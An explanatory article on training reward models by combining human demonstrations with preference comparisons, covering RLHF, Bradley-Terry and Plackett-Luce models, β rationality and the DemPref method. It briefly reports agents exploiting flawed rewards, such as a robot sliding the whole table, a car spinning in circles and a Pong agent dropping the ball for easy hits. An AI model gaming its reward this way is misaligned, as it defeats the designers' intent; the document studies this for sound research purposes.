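# Combining demonstrations and preference rankings to train reward models with less human time

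## Demonstrations, rankings and reward models

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI agent's behaviour. Researchers use one when nobody can write the goal down as a formula, and they train the agent to earn high scores. The reward model learns what to score highly from people, who can provide demonstrations by performing the task themselves, or preferences and rankings by comparing the agent's attempts. Both take up people's time. Since at least 2018, researchers have combined the two, arguing that each makes up for weaknesses of the other, and partly to reduce the number of questions a person has to answer while the agent learns.

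### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent is a program that acts in some environment step by step: it observes the current state, takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, these days usually a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions that results, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory. After each step the agent also receives a reward, which is just a number, and training changes the policy so that these numbers add up to as much as possible over time. (Most formulations multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that a point now counts for more than a point much later.)

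*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its example. The state is the image on the screen, or the last few images if motion matters. The actions are the moves the player can make with the controls, and the reward is the game's score.

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks outside games have no score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A robot's reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it isn't clear which function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure whether a table is clean. A designer can write a function that roughly fits, but the agent will then optimise that function, including its errors.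 Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe two such cases from simulation. A robot that was supposed to slide a block across a table learned to slide the whole table. A car rewarded for keeping up its speed on the highway learned to spin rapidly in circles.

Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many researchers never run into this problem because they report results on standard benchmarks, for which someone else has already defined the reward. Roy adds that in a real application, the choice of reward can determine whether the project works.

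### Two uses of a demonstration

A demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produces by performing the task. With a robot arm, the expert may move the arm by hand or steer it remotely. With a language model, a demonstration is a prompt with an answer that a person wrote.

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy the expert's action in each state of the demonstrations. It needs no reward, and the agent doesn't have to practise in the environment. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to fly down a forest trail this way, from images recorded by a hiker's cameras along with the direction the hiker walked. But when the agent makes a small mistake, it reaches a state that the expert never visited. It has no example to follow there, so it makes a larger mistake and moves even further from the demonstrations.

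Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which the demonstrations are good behaviour, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy for that reward. As Zhang and colleagues outline it, most IRL algorithms start with a random policy. They run the policy, compare its trajectories with the expert's to estimate a reward, and train a new policy on that reward, repeating these steps until the policy behaves much like the expert. This takes a lot of computation, because every round contains a complete reinforcement learning problem. But the agent practises in the environment during training, so it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, which mostly removes the drift seen in behavioural cloning.

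IRL also needs an assumption about how people's demonstrations relate to the reward they have in mind. Demonstrations alone can't determine the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the expert's. A common assumption is that experts are competent but noisy, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) adopt it for their robots in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The more reward a trajectory earns, the more likely the expert is to produce it, and the rationality coefficient β sets how strongly this likelihood depends on the reward. The demonstrations carry no information about the reward when β is 0, while an expert with a very high β almost always produces the best trajectory.

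### The preference loop

A preference is a person's judgment of which of two trajectories or clips is better. A ranking puts two or more trajectories in order from best to worst, so a preference is a ranking of two. To give either one, a person only has to recognise good behaviour, which matters for tasks that nobody can demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. This behaviour seems hard to demonstrate or to write a reward for.

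Their method is the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human preferences and trains the policy on its scores. It goes like this:

1. The policy acts in the environment and a program stores the trajectories. At the very start the policy is random.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from these trajectories, each clip one to two seconds long. Christiano and colleagues train three reward models side by side, draw ten times as many candidate pairs as they need, and keep the pairs on which the three disagree most.
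3. A person watches both clips and answers that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The program throws away pairs of the last kind.
4. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the scores that the reward model gives. The new policy produces new trajectories, and the loop starts again.

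*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes much the same loop as four consecutive phases. In the original, the parts run at the same time and pass clips, answers and updated reward models to each other as these become ready.

A live query is a question that a person must answer while the agent is learning. In this loop, it is the comparison in step 3. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and the runs with real people needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Human interaction time is a wider measure that includes time spent demonstrating, answering queries and waiting for the next query. Because people are slow and cost money, researchers often run the same experiment with a synthetic annotator, a program that answers each query from the task's known true reward. This requires a task with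 a true reward, so the tasks in such experiments don't strictly need a reward model.

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the human comparisons early in training, and the results were poor. As the policy improves, it reaches states that the early clips didn't cover, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Any stored data, including demonstrations, is subject to this problem.

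### From comparisons to a reward

Step 4 has to turn answers like "the left one" into a function that produces numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score at one step, and $R(A)$ for the sum of those scores over clip $A$. The model then assumes that a person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ with probability

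$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Suppose the reward model gives clip $A$ a total of 2 and clip $B$ a total of 1. The difference is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose $A$ 73% of the time. If the totals are equal, it predicts 50%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

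Fitting runs the formula backwards. The answers are known and the rewards are not, so the program adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the answers as well as they can. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Big[ \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \Big],$$

where $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$ if the person chose $A$, the reverse if they chose $B$, and both are one half if they called it a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses $A$ as predicted and 1.31 if they choose $B$. A surprising answer therefore pushes the reward model harder than an expected one.

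People sometimes press the wrong button even when the comparison is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, which limits how much a single careless answer can distort the reward model.

The formula uses only differences in reward, so clips with totals of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, call this an identifiability problem, because comparisons can show how much better one response is than another but not how good either is in absolute terms. The rewards also have no natural unit. Programmers rescale them to a fixed average and spread before the policy trains on them, since reinforcement learning algorithms can be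 very sensitive to the size of the reward.

For a ranking of more than two trajectories, the same idea becomes the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all the trajectories, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and carries on until none are left. If $\tau_1$ is the trajectory they put first, $\tau_2$ the one they put second, and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

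$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}.$$

If three trajectories have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1, the person ranks the best one first with probability 0.67, then picks correctly between the other two with probability 0.73. The probability of the correct ranking is therefore about 49%, and that of the exact reverse is about 2%. With two trajectories and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The model assumes that the odds of choosing one trajectory over another don't depend on which others are available, which is convenient but may not hold for people.

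Palan and colleagues use this model because asking only for a favourite wastes information. A person who has watched three trajectories to name the best one usually has a view on the other two as well.

Here β is again a rationality coefficient, this time for judging. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the 73% in the earlier example to 88%. It can differ from the β for demonstrations, because someone who is clumsy with a robot's controls may still judge its behavior well. Palan and colleagues keep the two separate. The Bradley-Terry formula above omits β, which makes no difference when the reward model is a neural network, because training can scale the network's scores to the same effect.

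### Three things that demonstrations can prepare

Many methods collect demonstrations first and ask for comparisons afterwards. Papers tend to call the first stage "pretraining", but the word has other meanings. In work on language models, it normally means the initial training on large amounts of text, before anyone has demonstrated or compared anything. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues "pretrain" their reward model on comparisons of clips from a random policy. They use no demonstrations, and people still have to make every one of those comparisons. The effect of demonstrations on human time depends on whether they change the policy, the reward model, or the set of comparisons people are asked to make.

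Demonstrations are most often used to train the policy before any preferences are collected. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) train their agent to imitate an expert before they show an annotator any clips. A random policy tends to explore only a small part of a difficult game, so comparing clips of its behavior provides very little information. Language model developers similarly fine-tune a model on human-written answers before collecting comparisons of its outputs, which Liu and colleagues describe as the standard order. In both cases, this first step improves the policy but does not train the reward model.

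Reward-model pretraining, in the strict sense, means fitting the reward model to demonstrations or other stored data before the first live query. Palan and colleagues use IRL to turn demonstrations into a probability distribution over possible reward functions, so many candidate rewards are already unlikely before they ask the first question. Demonstrations can also be used to generate labels automatically. A program pairs a clip from a demonstration with a clip of the agent's own behaviour and records the demonstration as the winner, without asking anyone. Ibarz and colleagues offer this as an option, but in their protocol the reward model starts with both the automatic labels and the first batch of human answers.

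Demonstrations can also improve the ranking questions directly. In one version of their method, Palan and colleagues show the person the demonstration alongside two newly generated trajectories. The person ranks all three, and the top-ranked one carries over to the next question. Each question therefore contains at least one reasonable attempt, even when the two new trajectories are useless. This benefit doesn't depend on the reward model having learned anything from the demonstration beforehand.

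These effects are easy to confuse in an experiment. A better policy produces better clips, so preparing the policy also changes the questions. If an agent with demonstrations needs half as many comparisons as one without them, any of the three effects could be responsible. To attribute the difference to the reward model, an experimenter has to give both agents the same starting policy and the same way of choosing questions, and vary only what the reward model has learned before the first answer.

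## Why the two forms of feedback complement each other

Palan and colleagues write that preference queries are "comparatively more accurate but less informative than demonstrations", and most of the case for combining the two rests on these two claims. Ibarz and colleagues add that demonstrations lead the agent to situations it would hardly ever find by itself, and that preference judgments can take it past the demonstrator's skill. Each of these four claims holds in some settings and fails in others. A formula that covers both kinds of feedback makes it easier to tell when each one holds.

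### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice. A person picks from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, usually choosing a good one but not always the best. The options needn't be trajectories, so a grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. For example, someone who switches a robot off had two options, to press the button or to do nothing. Pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot stops and stays where it is, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The switch-off is therefore evidence that the first trajectory has more reward than the second.

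The probability that the person picks option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}},$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a trajectory and β is the rationality coefficient. (If an option stands for several possible trajectories, their average reward goes in the exponent.) Jeon and colleagues call feedback that fits this formula a reward-rational choice, and an implicit one if the person never sees the options laid out. They also give a reason for the exponential. Suppose you know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best one on average. The probability distribution that assumes nothing beyond this is the one above, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

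In a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains two trajectories, $\psi$ leaves them unchanged, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry with β put back in. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories $\Xi$ that the person could have produced:

$$P(\tau_D \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_D)}}{\sum_{\tau \in \Xi} e^{\beta R(\tau)}}.$$

The two cases differ only in the denominator, which has two terms for a comparison and an enormous number for a demonstration. Even 25 steps of an Atari game, with 18 possible actions at each step, allow more than $10^{31}$ sequences of actions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings and corrections.

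Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid in which a robot walks past a rug to a goal. The person may care about staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If the person never makes mistakes, each piece of feedback rules out some rewards. A comparison between a path over the rug and a path around it rules out every reward that makes walking on the rug good. It reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug shows that the person prefers it to every other path, including those that graze the rug and those that never reach the goal, so it also rules out rewards that favour a dirty rug or penalise reaching the goal.

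Nobody observes the options a person chose from when giving a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing them wrongly can make the inferred reward worse. If a joystick can't produce a certain movement, a program that counts this movement among the options will wrongly infer from its absence that the person didn't want it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note that nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance in an environment with random events. They instead model a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, one for each state the person actually reaches.

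Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, raise the more practical difficulty that the set of possible trajectories may be infinite, in which case no program can add up the formula's denominator term by term. A ranking also doesn't fit the formula as a single choice, so they write it as several choices, much as the Plackett-Luce model does.

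### How many bits a piece of feedback carries

The amount that a choice $c$ reveals about the reward is the mutual information between the two,

$$I(R; c) = H(c) - H(c \mid R).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is the program's uncertainty about which option the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the reward, because the person doesn't always choose consistently. $H(c)$ can't exceed $\log_2 |\mathcal{C}|$, where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of options, so a choice can't provide more than that many bits of information. It provides that much only if all the options seemed equally likely beforehand and the reward completely determines which one the person picks.

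A comparison of two trajectories can provide at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and a ranking of three can provide at most about 2.6 bits, since there are six possible orders. Real answers provide less. The people who labelled clips for Ibarz and colleagues made mistakes in 5 to 10% of cases, and at that error rate even a comparison whose two answers are equally likely beforehand provides only 0.5 to 0.7 bits. Ibarz and colleagues count human time at 750 answers an hour, which gives 400 to 535 bits an hour. Their own estimate is "a few hundred bits per hour" per person.

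The upper bound on information is far higher for demonstrations than for comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues used five demonstrations of Montezuma's Revenge, which together last about 20 minutes and contain 17,949 steps. With 18 possible actions per step, the demonstrations could hold up to 75,000 bits. A person could answer 250 comparisons in the same 20 minutes.

But most of those 75,000 bits have nothing to do with the reward. Many action sequences are equally good ways to play the game, so $H(c \mid R)$ is large even for an expert. Feedback also can't reveal more about the reward than was unknown at the start. Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 candidate rewards. If all of them are equally likely at the start, there are just under 10 bits to learn.

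A small example shows how much depends on β. Suppose a robot arm has to deliver a cup, and the program doesn't know whether the person wants it fast or slow, or whether the arm should carry it high or low. That makes four candidate rewards, or 2 bits if they are equally likely. The arm can follow 1,000 trajectories. Four of them deliver the cup, one for each combination of speed and height, and they earn 2 points for each of the person's two wishes that they satisfy. The other 996 drop the cup and earn nothing. A comparison shows two deliveries that differ only in speed, while a demonstration is a choice from all 1,000 trajectories. The information in bits is then:

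| | One comparison | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| β = 2 | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| β = 3 | 0.98 | 1.94 |
| Upper bound (log₂ of the number of options) | 1 | 9.97 |

At β = 1 the demonstrator drops the cup 93% of the time, and the program can't learn anything from a dropped cup about how they wanted it delivered. At β = 3 they drop it less than 1% of the time, and the program can learn almost everything about how they wanted it delivered from one demonstration.

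Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated grids of coloured squares. Comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β, even when both kinds of feedback had the same β. In an earlier experiment, Jeon and colleagues had a program choose at each of ten turns whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison, and averaged the results over 50 different true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed down the candidate rewards fastest at first but soon stopped helping, and comparisons were better for fine adjustments afterwards. The simulated people in that experiment never made mistakes, though, so it only covers the case of very high β. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that starting with demonstrations isn't always safe.

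These figures also count items of feedback, which take different amounts of time. At 750 answers an hour, a one-minute demonstration takes as long as about twelve comparisons, so it saves time only if it provides more information than they would. In the cup example it can't, because a handful of comparisons would determine both wishes. The information argument for demonstrations is much stronger for a neural network that has to score any possible screen of a video game, because it has far more to learn.

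### What people do and what they want from a machine

Demonstrating a task can be hard even for someone who knows what they want. Palan and colleagues point out that the remote controls for robots are noisy, and that many have fewer degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) than the robot. Choosing between two finished trajectories doesn't require operating the controls.

A skilled demonstration can also mislead, because people don't always want a machine to act the way they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. On a later day, they rode as passengers in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers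 didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own, and changed the scenery so they wouldn't recognise the drive.

The students' ratings as passengers showed that they tended to prefer a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. They believed that the style they preferred was their own, but the style they took for theirs correlated little with how they had actually driven. So a car that learned from their demonstrations would have been too aggressive for them, even though they might well have asked for a car that drives like they do.

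The sample was small, only fifteen students in a simulator, and the effect may not be universal. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports on a study by Nojoumian and Craig in which one group, people who at least somewhat trusted self-driving cars, did want a car that matched their own driving.

Attitudes to risk cause a different kind of mismatch. In a study from *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), people stacked cups with a robot. They could build a stable tower for a guaranteed reward or an unstable one with a higher expected reward, and they overwhelmingly chose the stable one. A robot that modelled them as noisily rational predicted they would build the unstable tower, so it got in their way and had to replan. A robot whose model allowed for risk aversion predicted their choice correctly.

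Bıyık and colleagues cite this as a case where people's actions don't match their reward. But people may have wanted the safe tower, in which case their actions did match their reward and the experiment had assumed the wrong one. Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because a clip shows the outcome and the person judging it takes no risk. However, a reckless attempt that happened to succeed will look good in a clip.

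Judgments also have systematic errors. When people judged clips of Pong for Ibarz and colleagues, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, since the restart offered an easy hit. A comparison also doesn't show how much better the winner was, so a clip worth 10 points gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100. The evidence supports the fairly modest claim that comparisons are more accurate than demonstrations where the controls are difficult or where people want something other than what they do.

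### Finding something worth comparing

The cup example compared two successful deliveries, which someone had to find first. If a program picked two of the 1,000 trajectories at random, 99% of the time the person would be comparing two dropped cups, and their answer would carry no information, however good their judgment.

Annotators often cannot rank clips from an untrained agent in a difficult game. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, and the annotator can only answer that both are equally good. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in either game. Demonstrations fixed this in Montezuma's Revenge by taking the agent to places where clips differ. In Pong, where even a beginner sometimes hits the ball, agents did equally well with or without demonstrations.

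In Palan and colleagues' work, a program uses a model of the robot's movements to compute trajectories to show people, so the robot doesn't have to find good behaviour by chance. But the program has to search a large and complicated space of movements. A demonstration shortens this search, which otherwise often takes a long time to reach even the rough region where the true reward lies.

Comparisons can also teach the reward model about states that the demonstrations never reach. Demonstrations mostly show what happens when things go well. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car that has learned to merge from a few demonstrations and then meets an aggressive driver, unlike anyone in those examples. If the car keeps matching the demonstrations, it may crash. People can compare anything the agent does, including mistakes that no expert would make.

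### Going beyond the demonstrator

A person can tell which of two Pong clips is better without playing well, so comparisons can help an agent outperform its demonstrator. The expert who recorded the Pong demonstrations for Ibarz and colleagues lost by an average of 8 points, so an agent that copied the expert perfectly would also lose. Agents trained on comparisons won by about 19 points, with or without the demonstrations. Those comparisons came from a synthetic annotator, and results with human annotators were clearly worse.

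Strictly, this limit on demonstrations applies only to copying. IRL infers a reward, and the formula above allows for a demonstrator who doesn't fully maximize it, so a policy trained on the inferred reward can do better than the person it learned from. This requires inferring the right goal from demonstrations that contain mistakes. Random mistakes may cancel out over many demonstrations, but a strategy that the expert never tries is harder to recover. In Breakout, for example, the expert never dug a tunnel through the wall to bounce the ball around behind it, although this strongly affects the score.

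Judging also works only while a person can tell good from excellent. Once they can't, their answers are close to random and the agent stops learning from them.

### Where the argument runs into trouble

Some comparisons are too hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that wants to learn how fast a person would like it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. It could split the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph. A perfect judge's answer would provide one bit of information, but the two merges look identical to a human, so $H(c \mid R)$ is also close to one bit and the answer gives the car almost no information. The car should therefore account for the person's uncertainty when choosing a question. If people like a speed less the further it is from their ideal, asking about 22 or 28 mph splits the range at the same point, and most people could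 answer.

A wrong value of β does more damage. Suppose a demonstration earns 1 point less than the best available trajectory. Under the true reward, the formula gives it a probability of at most $e^{-\beta}$, which is 37% if the program assumes β = 1 and 0.7% if it assumes β = 5. A program that overestimates the demonstrator's skill by setting β too high will therefore tend to reject the true reward in favour of one that scores the mistake highly. Ghosal and colleagues prove that setting β too low is safer. If the demonstrator never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations of the demonstrations whatever β the program assumes, and a low value only leaves the program less certain.

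It is better to measure β, separately for each kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues do this by giving people a known reward and asking them to give demonstrations or comparisons based on it. When the feedback was very poor, this led to much better reward estimates than the usual default of β = 1. But they collected 20 pieces of feedback to estimate β and then only 5 to learn the unknown reward. Unless one estimate can be reused for many tasks, measuring β could use up the time that combining the two kinds of feedback was supposed to save. They chose this procedure for its simplicity, and suggest that a program could also estimate β from feedback about the unknown reward itself.

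Demonstrations and comparisons can also be redundant. In the cup example with β = 2, a demonstration leaves an average of 0.68 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty. A comparison that would provide 0.87 bits by itself can then add no more than 0.68. With β = 3, a demonstration leaves almost no uncertainty for a comparison to resolve. Asking only about what the demonstrations left open reduces the overlap, and DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues, learns from fewer questions than a method without demonstrations. Brown and colleagues found that combining several types of feedback was often beneficial, but not always.

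The way programs combine the evidence can create a subtler redundancy. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the pieces of feedback, each with its own β, which assumes that the pieces are independent given the reward. If the same misunderstanding of the task affects both a person's demonstrations and their rankings, the program counts that mistake twice and gives it too much weight.

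Finally, some tasks can't be demonstrated at all, like the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught with comparisons alone. Demonstrations can't provide the rough first estimate for these tasks, but something else may be able to. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm has to move efficiently while keeping the right distance from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 candidate rewards. The designer writes an approximate reward that works in two training environments, then improves one of the robot's trajectories, and finally answers a single comparison. All the candidates that remain produce the right movement, both in the training environments and in two new ones.

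## Turning demonstrations into a starting belief about the reward

The first stage of DemPref is the clearest example of reward-model pretraining. In this stage, Palan and colleagues turn demonstrations into a probability distribution over possible rewards. The demonstrations change only the estimate of the reward, because there is no policy yet for them to improve. Bıyık and colleagues extended the method in a journal article that includes the original simulations and user study.

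### A reward with three or four unknown numbers

DemPref can only learn rewards of a simple form. A designer first chooses some features, which are numbers that summarise a trajectory. In a task called Fetch, after the robot it uses, an arm with seven joints has to reach a goal while avoiding a box and staying low over the table. The three features correspond to the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the box. If $\Phi(\tau)$ is the list of features of trajectory $\tau$, its reward is

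$$R(\tau) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\tau) = \omega_1 \Phi_1(\tau) + \omega_2 \Phi_2(\tau) + \dots$$

The weight vector $\omega$ contains one weight for each feature. For the simulated version of Fetch, Palan and colleagues chose the weights −0.6, −0.3 and 0.9. The arm therefore loses reward for being far from the goal or high above the table, and gains reward for keeping away from the box. The program is given the features but not the weights, so it has to learn the three weights to learn the reward.

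Doubling all the weights doubles every reward, which doesn't change which trajectory is best. The program therefore considers only weight vectors with a length of at most 1. Before it uses any demonstrations, it treats them all as equally plausible.

### From a demonstration to a belief

The program's belief about the reward is a probability distribution over weight vectors. To update it using Bayes' rule, the program multiplies the old probability of each weight vector by the probability that a person with those weights would have done what this person did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

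DemPref treats the demonstrator as competent but noisy, and assumes that they give each demonstration without regard to the earlier ones. For demonstrations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, the program then computes the belief

$$b_0(\omega) \propto P(\omega)\, \exp\Big(\beta\, \omega \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi(\tau_i)\Big).$$

Here $P(\omega)$ is the belief before the demonstrations, $b_0$ is the belief before the first question, and $\propto$ stands for the rescaling. The larger the rationality coefficient β, the more the belief concentrates on the weight vectors that give the demonstrations the most reward.

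Suppose a task has two features and only four weight vectors are possible. The person may care only about the first feature, care about both equally, care only about the second, or want more of the second and less of the first. If all four are equally likely, the program starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The person then gives one demonstration with feature values (3, 1), and the program assumes β = 1.

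| Weights | Reward of the demonstration | Exponential of that reward | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.50 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 16.9 | 0.42 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | −1.41 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

(The 0.71 is $1/\sqrt{2}$ rounded, so the vector has length 1.) The exponentials add up to 40, and dividing each by that total gives the belief. The uncertainty has fallen to about 1.3 bits, most of it about whether the person cares about the second feature at all.

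A comparison can now help settle that. Suppose the program shows the person two trajectories with features (2, 0) and (1, 2), and they choose the first. If β is also 1 for comparisons, a person with weights (1, 0) would make that choice 73% of the time, and one with weights (0.71, 0.71) only 33% of the time. Multiplying the belief by these probabilities and rescaling raises the probability of (1, 0) from 0.50 to 0.71. Without the demonstration, the same answer would have raised it from 0.25 to 0.57.

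With real features there are infinitely many weight vectors, so the program can't list them in a table. Bıyık and colleagues instead use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to draw a large sample in which more plausible vectors appear more often. The algorithm starts from one weight vector and proposes another. It always moves to the new vector if that vector is more plausible, and moves half the time if it is half as plausible. This requires only the ratio of the two plausibilities, so the program never has to calculate the equivalent of the 40 in the example.

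### The term that the formula leaves out

Another total does matter, and DemPref's formula omits it. It is the denominator in the probability of a demonstration, which adds up the exponentials for all possible trajectories $\Xi$:

$$Z(\omega) = \sum_{\tau \in \Xi} e^{\beta\, \omega \cdot \Phi(\tau)}.$$

DemPref uses only the numerator and omits the denominator, $Z$. This can distort the result because the program compares different rewards for one trajectory, and $Z$ depends on the reward weights. Omitting $Z$ would be harmless if the program compared different trajectories under one reward, since $Z$ would be the same for all of them. Ghosal and colleagues keep $Z$, which they can calculate exactly in their small grids. For a robot arm with continuous movements, a program would have to approximate $Z$ separately for every weight vector it considers.

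Without $Z$, the program ignores what else the person could have done. Suppose that the robot in the example can produce just two trajectories, with features (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first feature is 3 either way, so we can't tell from the person's choice whether they value it. Someone with weights (1, 0) would have no reason to prefer either trajectory. The weights that best explain choosing (3, 1) are (0, 1), which describe a person who cares only about the second feature.

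With the denominator, the four candidates have probabilities of 0.17, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.27, in the order of the table. The uncertainty barely falls, from 2 bits to 1.97. DemPref's formula still gives 0.50 to (1, 0) and only 0.07 to (0, 1), which is more confidence than the demonstration justifies.

Much of this error comes from the choice of zero point. If the designer subtracts 3 from the first feature of every trajectory, neither the task nor the belief given by the full formula changes. DemPref's formula now gives 0.13, 0.26, 0.35 and 0.26, which is close to the right answer. The zero point matters in practice because many of the features in the DemPref experiments correspond to distances. A plain distance can't be negative, so DemPref's formula always pushes its weight upwards, even when the demonstrator was trying to keep the distance small. How much this affected the results depends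 on how the program centred and scaled the features.

Comparisons don't have this problem, because anything the two trajectories have in common cancels out. The answers can therefore correct a bad starting belief, unless that belief makes the true weights so implausible that correcting it takes a very large number of answers.

### How far to trust the demonstrator

A small β helps protect against such a belief. Palan and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for choices between trajectories, trusting people's judgment much more than their skill with the controls. In the four-candidate example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 changes the probabilities to 0.29, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.19, and leaves 1.98 of the 2 bits of uncertainty.

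But the effect of these values depends on the scale of the features. If the features add up over a hundred time steps, rewards are a hundred times larger than for a single step, and a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 10 on a single step. Bıyık and colleagues give 0.02 as their default for demonstrations, although they report the same simulation results as the original paper, which gives 0.1. In a different experiment, they raise it to 0.2 because the demonstration there is the best trajectory in their data and contains no human error.

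DemPref fixes these values in advance and uses them for everyone. Ghosal and colleagues tested measuring β instead, with seven people who moved through a simulated grid with slippery controls. For demonstrations, the measured β led to better reward estimates than the default of 1. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly.

β also can't describe every kind of mistake. It assumes that errors are random and become rarer the more reward they cost. In further simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β helped with short-sighted demonstrators, who undervalue later rewards, but not with demonstrators who misjudge how likely good outcomes are. Someone who always stops short of the goal because the joystick is awkward makes the same error in every demonstration. A smaller β makes the program less confident in the wrong conclusion, but it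 doesn't tell the program what the person was trying to do.

### How many comparisons one demonstration replaced

Palan and colleagues tested the first stage in simulation by starting the program with zero, one or three demonstrations and then asking a synthetic annotator 25 questions. They ran each condition eight times on three tasks. The tasks were Fetch; Driver, in which a car has to drive safely down a highway; and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Driver and Lunar Lander have four features each, such as the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles in Driver.

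They measured accuracy as the average alignment (the cosine of the angle) between the true weights and the weight vectors in the belief. The alignment is 1 if all the vectors point in the true direction and 0 if they are all at right angles to it. In the four-candidate example, if the true weights are (1, 0), the demonstration raises the alignment from 0.25 to 0.80.

With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the program reached an accuracy that took two to three and a half times as many comparisons without it:

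| Task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 |

So one demonstration replaced 20, 25 and 10 comparisons. The figures of 30 and 35 exceed the 25 questions per run that both papers report, so they must come from longer runs or from extending the curves, and are best read as approximate.

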